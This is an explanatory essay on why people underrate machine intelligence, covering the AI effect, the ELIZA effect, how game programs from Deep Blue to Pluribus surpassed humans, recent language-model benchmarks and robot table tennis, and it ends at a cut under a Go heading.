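# Why people underrate what machines can do: the record in games and since

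## What it means to underrate a machine

Computer programs now play chess, Go, backgammon and many other games better than any human. Some of these victories came years before informed people expected them, and afterwards many observers decided that the game had been a poor test of intelligence. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) tend to sum up such reactions by saying that people underrate machines. The claim matters beyond games, since a public that misjudges what machines can do is likely to prepare badly for them. It is also hard to test, because "underrate" covers several different mistakes and people make the opposite mistakes too.

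Chess is the standard example. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) quotes several experts in the late 1950s who thought that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Critics replied that it had won by brute force, searching through vast numbers of possible moves, and that this had little to do with understanding. Kasparov said he had glimpsed real intelligence and creativity in some of its moves. The critics accepted that the machine had won but questioned how strong a sign of intelligence the win was.

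### Three different mistakes

Underrating ability means believing that machines cannot yet do something they already do. A demonstration can correct this belief immediately. Underrating pace means expecting an achievement later than it arrives, which nobody can confirm until it arrives. Discounting means giving a result less credit because a machine produced it, or because people now understand how the machine did it. A demonstration does not correct discounting, because the person already accepts that the machine succeeded.

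A person can make any one of these mistakes without the other two. In 2014 Bostrom rated computer poker as superhuman in some variants and slightly below the best humans in one of the main ones. A card player who was sure that year that no program could beat a strong human at any form of poker would have been wrong about ability. Shown the results, the same player might have admired the programs, and might have guessed correctly how soon they would beat the best humans at the remaining variants.

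Bostrom's entry on Go underrated only the pace of progress. By 2012 the best Go programs played fast games at the level of a very strong amateur, and they were improving by about one dan, or grade, a year. If that rate continued, he wrote, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. Progress sped up, and AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But Bostrom described the programs' strength accurately for the time, and in the same table he rated machines as fully superior to humans wherever that was true.

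*No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar, is an example of discounting alone. It accepts that computers keep performing "amazing feats" and explains that they can do everything people know how to instruct them to do, but it denies that any of this is thinking. No future feat of the same kind would surprise someone who holds this view or change their mind.

Discounting a machine's achievement is only sometimes a mistake. Bostrom thinks chess turned out to be a lesser triumph than many had imagined. People had supposed, "perhaps not unreasonably", that grandmaster chess required the ability to learn abstract concepts, plan flexibly, reason cleverly about strategy and perhaps model the opponent's thoughts. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, so its win in 1997 showed that chess didn't require those abilities, and observers were right to think less of chess as a sign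 of general intelligence. They would be wrong to think less of the machine's chess as well, or to apply the same verdict to the next machine without checking how narrow it is.

### The AI effect

One form of discounting is the AI effect, which *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) defines as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence as long as machines fail at it, and to decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds.

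The mathematician Alan Turing made this observation before it had a name. In a 1948 report, he wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we feel little temptation to see intelligence in it. Two people could therefore disagree about the same machine, and the doubter would be the one who had worked out its rules. Gonçalves connects this passage with Turing's choice of judges for the imitation game, which he proposed two years later and in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Turing wanted ordinary people as judges because, on Gonçalves's reading, he expected experts to explain the machine's performance away.

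Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the same reaction from the programmer's side. He wrote that programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but the magic crumbles once somebody explains the inner workings in plain language. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum hoped his readers would do the same with ELIZA.

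The best-known formulation comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, though most people misquote it slightly as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, the curriculum vitae on his own website, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and gives his original words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version is a joke about a research field that keeps moving on to unsolved problems, whereas Tesler's is about how people see themselves. Many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine can do must be something other than intelligence. He added that they treat the abilities of animals the same way. His correction appears to rest on his own memory, decades later, of a remark that had meanwhile become famous through Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

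Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the early AI history *Machines Who Think*, recalled that whenever programmers taught a computer something new, such as playing checkers well, a "chorus of critics" objected that this didn't count as thought. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) starts from this remark. McCorduck also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. John McCarthy, the main organiser of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which many people consider the start of the field, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that people come to see a system as mere computation once they understand it.

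Bostrom gave the idea its most general form. He wrote that the victories of game-playing programs might not seem impressive today because "our standards for what is impressive keep adapting to the advances being made". This explanation relies only on people getting used to advances, and doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence or on anyone's pride.

These sayings describe different things. McCarthy was talking about the label "AI", which programs that solve equations or prove theorems lost when they became ordinary tools. A mathematician can drop the label without thinking any less of the tool. Weizenbaum and Brooks were talking about how an explanation affects the person who hears it, and Tesler about a wish to keep something for humans. All of them worked in or close to the field, so they were well placed to notice when outsiders withheld credit, and perhaps quick to resent it. Their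 sayings are well-informed anecdotes, since none of them counted cases. Researchers have since tried to produce the effect in the laboratory.

According to Gonçalves, some critics denied that chess required intelligence almost half a century before Deep Blue won. Turing at first thought chess a good testing ground for machine intelligence. In 1949 his opponents, among them the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, dismissed it as unimpressive because it was bound by rules, and they demanded mastery of human language instead. This history complicates the usual account, given by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which chess was considered the epitome of intelligence until Deep Blue won. It also contradicts Krašovec's stronger claim that critics only ever deny that a task needs intelligence after a machine has done it. A later generation of experts thought more highly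 of chess, and a generation after that thought less of it again. Showing that people change their standards when a machine succeeds requires comparing the same people's views before and after.

Krašovec's main example, Go, has this weakness too. In his account, computer scientists before 2016 thought a program was at least a decade away from beating a top player, and commentators said the game required something like artistic intuition. After AlphaGo won, critics described Go as a closed puzzle with fixed rules. Kate Crawford attributed the program's surprising moves to the millions of games it had played: "This is not magic; it is statistical analysis at scale." Meredith Broussard wrote, "AlphaGo is not an intelligent machine, however. It has no consciousness." Krašovec accepts Crawford's description as factually correct but asks why statistical analysis at scale shouldn't count as intelligence.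 Nobody denies that Lee Sedol was using intelligence in the match because his play can be described as billions of neurons firing.

That is a good reply to the argument, but it leaves open whether anybody changed their mind, because the respect for Go before the match and the dismissal after it come from different writers. Krašovec also suggests that people deny machines intelligence because they experience their own intelligence as self-awareness and are sure that machines have none. Broussard's remark fits this explanation well. Crawford's fits Weizenbaum's better, since it describes how the program works and does not mention consciousness. Krašovec argues for the self-awareness explanation from a theory of consciousness and does not test it.

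### The ELIZA effect

The opposite error is called the ELIZA effect, after a program that Weizenbaum wanted his readers to regard as a curiosity. ELIZA held typed conversations in English, most famously imitating a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template attached to that word, and put the pieces back together in a new order. Given "It seems that you hate me", it picked out "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and produced "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule works for any other verb, whatever the verb means.

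Playing a therapist made ELIZA's simple program more convincing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and Weizenbaum insisted that they themselves supplied the background knowledge and insight they perceived in the conversation. He reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no numbers. He saw a danger, since people were already making important decisions based on computer output and had to judge each time how far to believe it.

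People now use "ELIZA effect" for any case in which someone reads more understanding into a program than it has. The story most often told about it is of Weizenbaum's secretary. In his 1967 account, reproduced in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew she was talking to a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story is weaker evidence for that than its fame suggests, because a person may want privacy from her employer while typing something personal, whatever she believes about the computer.

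Gonçalves calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect. How the two relate in practice is less settled. Krašovec suggests that they alternate, with people enjoying the illusion of a mind while programs were weak and denying programs any intelligence now that they are strong. But Weizenbaum described both reactions to a single program in one 1966 paper. Turing's 1948 remark accounts for that more easily, since it makes the judgment depend on what the observer knows about how the program works. It would also allow one person to make both errors at once, for example by reading sympathy into a chatbot's replies while refusing to believe that it can find the mistake in a contract.

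People also misjudge the pace of progress in both directions. Bostrom notes that since the 1940s people have often expected machines to reach human-level intelligence in about twenty years, and that up to the time he wrote, the expected date had receded by a year every year. Sceptics who said that machines would "never" do certain things had repeatedly been proved wrong. But he thought AI researchers had more typically erred by underestimating how hard it is to make a system work robustly on real-world tasks.

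### Terms, and what each kind of evidence can show

A superhuman program is reliably better than the best human at a stated task, though not necessarily at any other. A single win is not enough to show this. In 1979 the backgammon program BKG beat the world champion in an exhibition match, but its author, Hans Berliner, later put the win down to lucky dice. Backgammon programs became superhuman only after that match.

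A benchmark scores AI systems on a fixed set of tasks so that researchers can compare them. A single score can hide an odd mixture of strengths. Dr. Fill, a crossword program, finished in the top quarter of an otherwise human tournament in 2012. It completed the puzzle that people found hardest but failed on a couple of unusual ones, which had answers spelled backwards or written diagonally.

Bostrom reports surveys that asked experts by what year they gave a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance to a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, meaning that for each probability half the experts gave an earlier year and half a later one. An expert who gives even odds by 2040 also gives a real chance to arrival by 2030, so one early arrival doesn't show that the expert underrated the pace of progress. A long series of forecasts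 can show it, because about half of the events should come before their even-odds dates if the forecasters judge well. If nearly all of them do, the forecasters have been expecting progress too late.

No single kind of evidence is enough to show whether people underrate machines. Competition records show when a program beat which player and under what conditions, but not what anyone had expected. Evidence of expectations has to come from forecasts written down beforehand, because people who already know the outcome don't reliably remember what they expected. Most published forecasts, however, come from specialists. Surveys record what the wider public believes at a given date, but those beliefs must be compared with a record of what machines could do on that date to tell whether they underrate machines.

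Causes are harder to establish. Studies of fiction can trace where a picture of machines came from, and sociologists can describe how a profession or an institution keeps an estimate in place, but both usually have to infer causes from things that occurred together. An experimenter can show the same work to two groups chosen at random and tell only one of them that a machine made it. If that group rates the work lower by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

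## How machines passed the best human players, game by game

Most programs that beat human champions at board games before 2016 worked by searching a tree. The root is the current position, each legal move by either player leads to a new position, and the branches end in wins, losses and draws. A program that could search the whole tree would play perfectly, but no computer can do this for chess or Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives chess about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, which makes the number of possible games 124 digits long. For Go, with about 250 moves per position and 150 per game, the number has 360 digits. Game programs differ mainly in how they skip nearly all of the tree.

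### Chess: looking ahead and scoring the position

A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead, then uses an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by its features, to estimate who is winning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the features used at the time by Stockfish, the leading program, including each side's pieces, how freely they can move, the pawn structure and the king's safety. Programmers give each feature a weight, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the program adds up the weighted features. Deep Blue had a very similar design.

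The program then works backwards from the scores using a method called minimax. It assumes the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program, and it picks the best move available on its own turns.

Pruning lets the program skip most of the search. Suppose it has found that a knight move leads to an even position at worst. It then tries a bishop move and finds that the opponent's first reply wins a rook. It can drop the bishop move without checking the other replies, because the opponent could always choose that one. Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree and still finds the same move as a full search to the same depth. In the middle of an exchange of pieces, a count of material would mislead, so the program plays out the captures before scoring the position.

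In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov had won their first match the year before. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that a machine is superhuman, and better evidence came only some years later. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost 4–2 to a later version in 2006.

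### Go: learning where to look

Programs using the same method played Go far worse than the best human players. There were too many possible moves to follow, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on learning in games, no scientist could find rules of thumb good enough for such a subtle game.

Go programs improved with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays the game out many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. It runs most of these playouts on the moves that have done best so far. Programs using this method had reached the level of strong amateurs by the time Bostrom described them.

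AlphaGo added neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on very many adjustable values, set by training on examples. DeepMind trained them in three stages. In the first, a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an internet Go server. In positions it had not seen, it picked the expert's move 57 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent for the best earlier network. In the second stage, a copy of this network played against its own earlier versions, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. The resulting network beat Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, in 85 per cent of games without looking ahead.

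The third stage produced a value network, which estimates from a position alone who will win. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised their outcomes, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone. The team solved this by having the program play 30 million new games against itself and training the network on one position from each.

During a match AlphaGo put the networks to work in one search, repeating these steps many times before each move:

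1. Starting from the present position, it moves down the tree, choosing at each point the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
2. When it reaches a position beyond the explored part of the tree, it adds that position, and the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves that follow.
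3. It scores the new position twice, once with the value network and once by playing the game out with fast, crude moves, and averages the two.
4. It passes the score back along the path, updating Q and N for every move on it.

The search gives each move a bonus that is larger for more plausible moves and shrinks with each visit, so it starts with plausible moves without getting stuck on them. A move with a probability of 40 per cent starts with four times the bonus of a move with 10 per cent, but after nine visits its bonus has shrunk to a tenth of its original size, and the other move, if still unvisited, has the larger bonus. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has visited most.

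AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, even after giving it four free moves at the start. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, a professional and three-time European champion, by 5 games to 0, becoming the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. According to a University of Alberta timeline, it went on to beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but it was better at choosing which ones to evaluate.

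### Self-play from the rules alone

AlphaGo had first learned to play from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, knowing only the rules of Go. Later that year, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

AlphaZero has a single network that looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each move (p) and a prediction of the result (v). The program plays a game against itself, running a tree search before each move. The search produces its own set of move probabilities (π), which are usually better than the network's because the search has looked ahead. The game ends in a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's values, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

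l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The third keeps the adjustable values small, which discourages memorising. An improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better move probabilities to imitate.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips built for neural networks, to generate the games AlphaZero learned from, and 64 newer ones to train it. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours, the shogi champion program Elmo in under two, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in eight. People often cite the four hours without mentioning the chips. One TPU would have needed more than two years to generate as many chess games as the 5,000 did in that time.

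The fully trained program then played 100 games against each opponent. It beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and won 60 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. The conditions may have helped it a little, because Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which is not much for a program running on 64 processor threads.

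*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero did not, because it also had to play chess, where pawns move only forwards. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that beat Stockfish at chess could not play Go.

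### Poker: reasoning about hidden cards

Looking ahead in this way fails when players hide information. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program must choose first, in secret, and assumes that its opponent will pick each option a third of the time. If it looks one move ahead, rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero on average, so always playing rock seems as good as anything else. But an opponent who notices will play paper every time. Similarly, if a poker player bets only with the best possible hand, everybody else learns to fold. The value of a bet therefore depends on what the player would have done with other cards.

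Poker programs look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who alternates seats and follows the equilibrium strategy for each cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

Counterfactual regret minimization finds such strategies through self-play. The program starts by betting at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and calculates what every other available action would have earned, which it can do because it has access to the strategies of all the copies. The regret for an action is what that action would have earned minus what the player did earn.

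Say the program called a bet and lost 200 chips, when folding would have lost 50 and raising would have won 100. Its regret is 150 for folding and 300 for raising. Under the usual rule, the program chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret, so next time it raises two-thirds of the time and folds one-third. Its copies adapt too, which changes the regrets, and the process repeats. In two-player games of this kind, the average of all the strategies played approaches a Nash equilibrium.

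Libratus, an earlier program by Brown and Sandholm, used this approach in January 2017 to beat four specialists at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em (where players may bet any amount up to all their chips) over 120,000 hands. Pluribus, their 2019 program, played the more popular six-player game, where even a true equilibrium strategy can lose because the other players may be following a different equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore set themselves the practical goal of consistently beating elite professionals.

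Pluribus first computed a rough plan for the whole game. To keep this manageable, it treated similar hands as identical and considered only 1 to 14 bet sizes at each decision. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. During play, Pluribus refined the plan by searching ahead. Where each line of search stopped, it let every player continue in any of four ways: the original plan, or versions that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. This made unbalanced strategies, the poker equivalent of always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, do badly in the search. Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before acting on the one it had.

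Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. After a statistical correction that removes much of the luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The big blind is a forced bet, here $100, so Pluribus won about $4.80 a hand, a high rate against such players. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Elias holds the record for World Poker Tour titles and Ferguson has won six World Series of Poker events. Together they lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

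If Pluribus had been no better than the professionals, luck would have produced a result as good as the first about 3 times in 100, and one as good as the second about once in 100. Together, the two results are good evidence that Pluribus was better, though that evidence depends on statistics in a way that a 5–0 win at Go does not. Ferguson's losses alone could easily have been bad luck.

The hardware for playing changed a great deal over these matches. Brown and Sandholm collected most of the figures for comparison.

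| Program | Opponent | Result | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Garry Kasparov | 3½–2½ | 480 custom chips |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Fan Hui | 5–0 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four poker professionals | Won over 120,000 hands | 100 CPUs |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws | 4 TPUs |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Thirteen poker professionals | Won over 10,000 hands | 2 CPUs |

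CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are graphics chips that also suit neural networks.

### StarCraft, Dota 2, Diplomacy and Stratego

The best-known results in video games came with conditions. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar, with a cap on how fast it could act, ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players of the strategy game StarCraft II, but still below the very best. The same year, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 at Dota 2, a game between teams of five, but both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

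People then learned to beat both programs with experience. Brown and Sandholm suggest this was possible because neither program's training method guarantees a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that would protect it against clever opponents. The lack of this protection may also help explain how amateurs later beat strong Go programs.

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who negotiate in private and may break their promises. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. The league used short turns, and the result is weak evidence of how Cicero would fare against champions. In Stratego, where players cannot see the rank of the opposing pieces, DeepMind's DeepNash reached third place on a large online platform in 2022. In 2025 other researchers spent a few thousand dollars training a Stratego program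 that was far stronger than the top human players.

### The Elo scale, and why progress disappears from view

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that chess uses. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give ½. If A is 800 points weaker, the exponent is 2 and E is 1/101, so A can expect about one point in 100 games, perhaps from two draws and 98 losses.

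Suppose that one chess program is 800 points stronger than the world champion and its successor is 1,200 points stronger. The champion can expect to score one point in about 1,000 games against the successor. If there are no draws, the champion will lose a ten-game match 10–0 about nine times in ten against the first program and about 99 times in 100 against the second. Nobody watching these matches could tell that the program had improved, yet the new program would take about 91 per cent of the points in a match against the old one. Once programs are far enough ahead of the best humans, only games between programs show that they are still getting better, and few people follow those games.

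Even in these games, an improvement can be hard to see in the results. AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100 against Stockfish without losing a game, which corresponds to a rating difference of only about 100 points. Silver and colleagues point out that strong chess players often draw, which compresses the rating scale.

Ratings for chess programs and ratings for people are on separate scales, even when the numbers look comparable. The rating formula predicts results only from the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 to every rating on a list would leave every prediction unchanged. Chess federations calculate human ratings from games between people, while the lists for programs are based on games between programs, on particular hardware and at particular speeds. Connecting the two scales would take rated games between people and programs, which hardly anyone now plays. A program rated 3,600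 on its list is certainly stronger than a grandmaster rated 2,800 on the human one, but the gap between them need not be 800 points.

### How long the overtaking took

In 1983, the Bell Labs machine Belle became the first computer to earn the title of master, the level of a very strong amateur, from the US chess federation. Deep Blue's win came 14 years after Belle's title, and Kramnik's defeat came 23 years after it. Go took much less time. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four years after the strong amateur programs of 2012, and it beat Ke Jie the year after that. A chess master and a strong amateur at Go may not be equally far from the world champion, but from any reasonable starting point, machines took no longer in Go than in chess.

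Go programs made most of their progress at the end. Bostrom estimated that they improved by one amateur grade a year, which corresponds to roughly 230 Elo points, or a 79 per cent chance of beating the previous year's program. AlphaGo was then several grades stronger than any earlier program. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* pair the version that played in October 2015 with Fan Hui, a professional of the second grade, and the version that played five months later, in March 2016, with Lee Sedol, a professional of the ninth and highest grade.

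### General-purpose models at games

Unlike all the programs above, the language models behind chatbots were not built or trained for particular games, and at first they played traditional games badly. In August 2025 the data-science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4, which repeatedly lost its queen. Language models can also write game-playing software, which is a different skill from playing.

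*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, then played the resulting programs against ones written by people. In October 2026 the program from the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7 per cent of its games against the three strongest human-written programs. One hour is very little time for this kind of work, but McPheeters found no sign that the models were close to the test's maximum score.

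Another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests how well a system learns a game it has never seen. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people needed when they first played the game. A score of 100 per cent means that the system completed every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline.

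When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best score on its semi-private games was 0.51 per cent. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 per cent. The low score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the low score to the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its memory. One of the two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other let it condense a long history.

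Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happens and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent with this harness. Comparing that with 7.78 per cent overstates the improvement, because the team used the public games, on which Sol had already scored 13.33 per cent, and reran the games that went badly, keeping the higher score. Neither difference comes close to explaining the whole gap.

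In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own harness (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100 per cent, again with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). So within nine months models went from scoring almost nothing to matching first-time human players, though people who had practised these games would set a higher standard. Anyone who judged the models by the standard score in July would have greatly underestimated them.

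### Robots, and where people still win

In chess, shogi and six-player poker, people have no realistic chance of beating the best programs. They still win at physical sports, though their lead in table tennis is now small. Sony AI's robot Ace played its first serious matches in April 2025. It won three of five matches against elite amateurs and lost both matches against professionals, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*.

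A year later Ace was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight of them between February and April 2026, under official rules. Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and Miu Hirano, who had once been fifth. Sony AI had retrained the robot in an improved simulation, added professional players' shots to its training, and given it stronger motors and faster vision.

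The men did better against Ace. Ono, whose best world ranking was 296th, won every match he played. Ryuzaki, once ranked 99th, won two of three, and Igarashi won one of two. Hirano thought Ace might rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. This fits Sony AI's measurements, which showed that Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but could not match their heaviest spin.

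These results call for caution because about half the opponents played in internal assessments without external umpires, and the professionals had never played Ace before. Hirano said she could not read its intentions or unnerve it as she would a person. Some of that disadvantage might fade with practice, as it did for players of StarCraft and Dota 2. People may also learn from the robot. Nature Asia reports that the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura saw Ace play a shot he had never thought possible, and came to believe that humans could play it too.

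Robots with human-like bodies are much further behind. In August 2026 a humanoid robot played singles against the retired tennis player Zheng Jie in Beijing. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes it returning forehands and backhands and reading some of her spin. When she hit a high, looping ball, it lost its balance and fell on its back, but got up within seconds. Humanoids also competed at table tennis at the same event, but Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that they had no built-in vision and relied on ten cameras mounted around the table.

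## What people predicted about games, and how they explained the results

The best-known wrong prediction about computers and games comes from a 1957 lecture that Herbert Simon wrote with Allen Newell and delivered himself. They predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon and Newell had helped build one of the first programs that could find proofs in logic. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints the chess prediction with others from the lecture, including that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued.

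Deep Blue won 40 years after Simon and Newell's prediction, instead of the ten they expected. They had few programs to go on. One played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several knew "the rudiments of chess", and Simon warned the audience that successful examples were still rare. Their confidence came from a theory. They believed they were discovering how people solve ill-defined problems, and that any large computer could solve them the same way.

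### Chess: too early, then too late

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He noted that no program could yet play even amateur chess, with two of the ten years left. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. People often retell this as the defeat of a man who said machines would never play chess, but Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of the day. He was right about the ten-year deadline. His deeper argument was that experts see what matters in a position without working through the possibilities one by one, and that there would be too many possibilities for a program to work through. He was wrong about the programs, because in chess it was sufficient to work through possibilities fast enough.

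John McCarthy made a more modest forecast in August 1968, at a party during a conference in Edinburgh. He had just lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*).

Levy later wrote that no program before 1977 was good enough to be worth a formal match, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In 1978 he beat the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto by 3½ points to 1½ (the Chessprogramming wiki lists the result of each game). Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him in 1989, so McCarthy's prediction was at most 11 years too early.

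By the time of the Toronto match, opinion had swung the other way. In 1976 the psychologist Eliot Hearst, himself a strong player, wrote that a current program could win a game against a master only if the master made a once-a-year blunder, perhaps while drunk and playing 50 games at once. Two years later Chess 4.7 won a game against Levy, and by 1982 two programs were playing at master level. The improvement surprised people because it didn't come from any new theory. Dan and Kathleen Spracklen, who wrote the home-computer program Sargon, attributed 90 per cent of it to speed and 10 per cent to better judgment of positions.

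At a computer chess championship in 1982, several experts guessed when a program would become world champion. Monty Newborn, Levy's co-author, said five years, the Spracklens said 15, and Ken Thompson, who had helped to build Belle, said more than 20. Some said never. The most common guess was around the year 2000. It happened in 1997, exactly when the Spracklens had predicted. Thompson was too pessimistic, although he was one of the people who knew most about the strongest machine. Two years after these guesses, another panel could not agree whether a program would ever become champion, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

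Forecasters could have come close by extrapolating from chess ratings. Over the four decades before Deep Blue's win, the best programs gained about 40 Elo points a year and the best humans about two. When Belle became a master in 1983, it was roughly 500 points behind the world champion. At 38 points a year, that gap would close in about 13 years, in 1996. This makes the method look better than it would have been at the time, since the average includes years after 1983, but a rough version of the trend was already visible.

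Douglas Hofstadter made a different kind of mistake in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He misjudged what winning at chess required. He predicted that no chess program would ever beat everyone. A more general program might, but it would have to be one "of general intelligence", as moody as a person, and it might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembers finding this far-fetched even in 1979. Hofstadter gave no date, and even a correct estimate of the speed of progress would not have led him to foresee Deep Blue.

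### Go: a hundred years, or ten, or four

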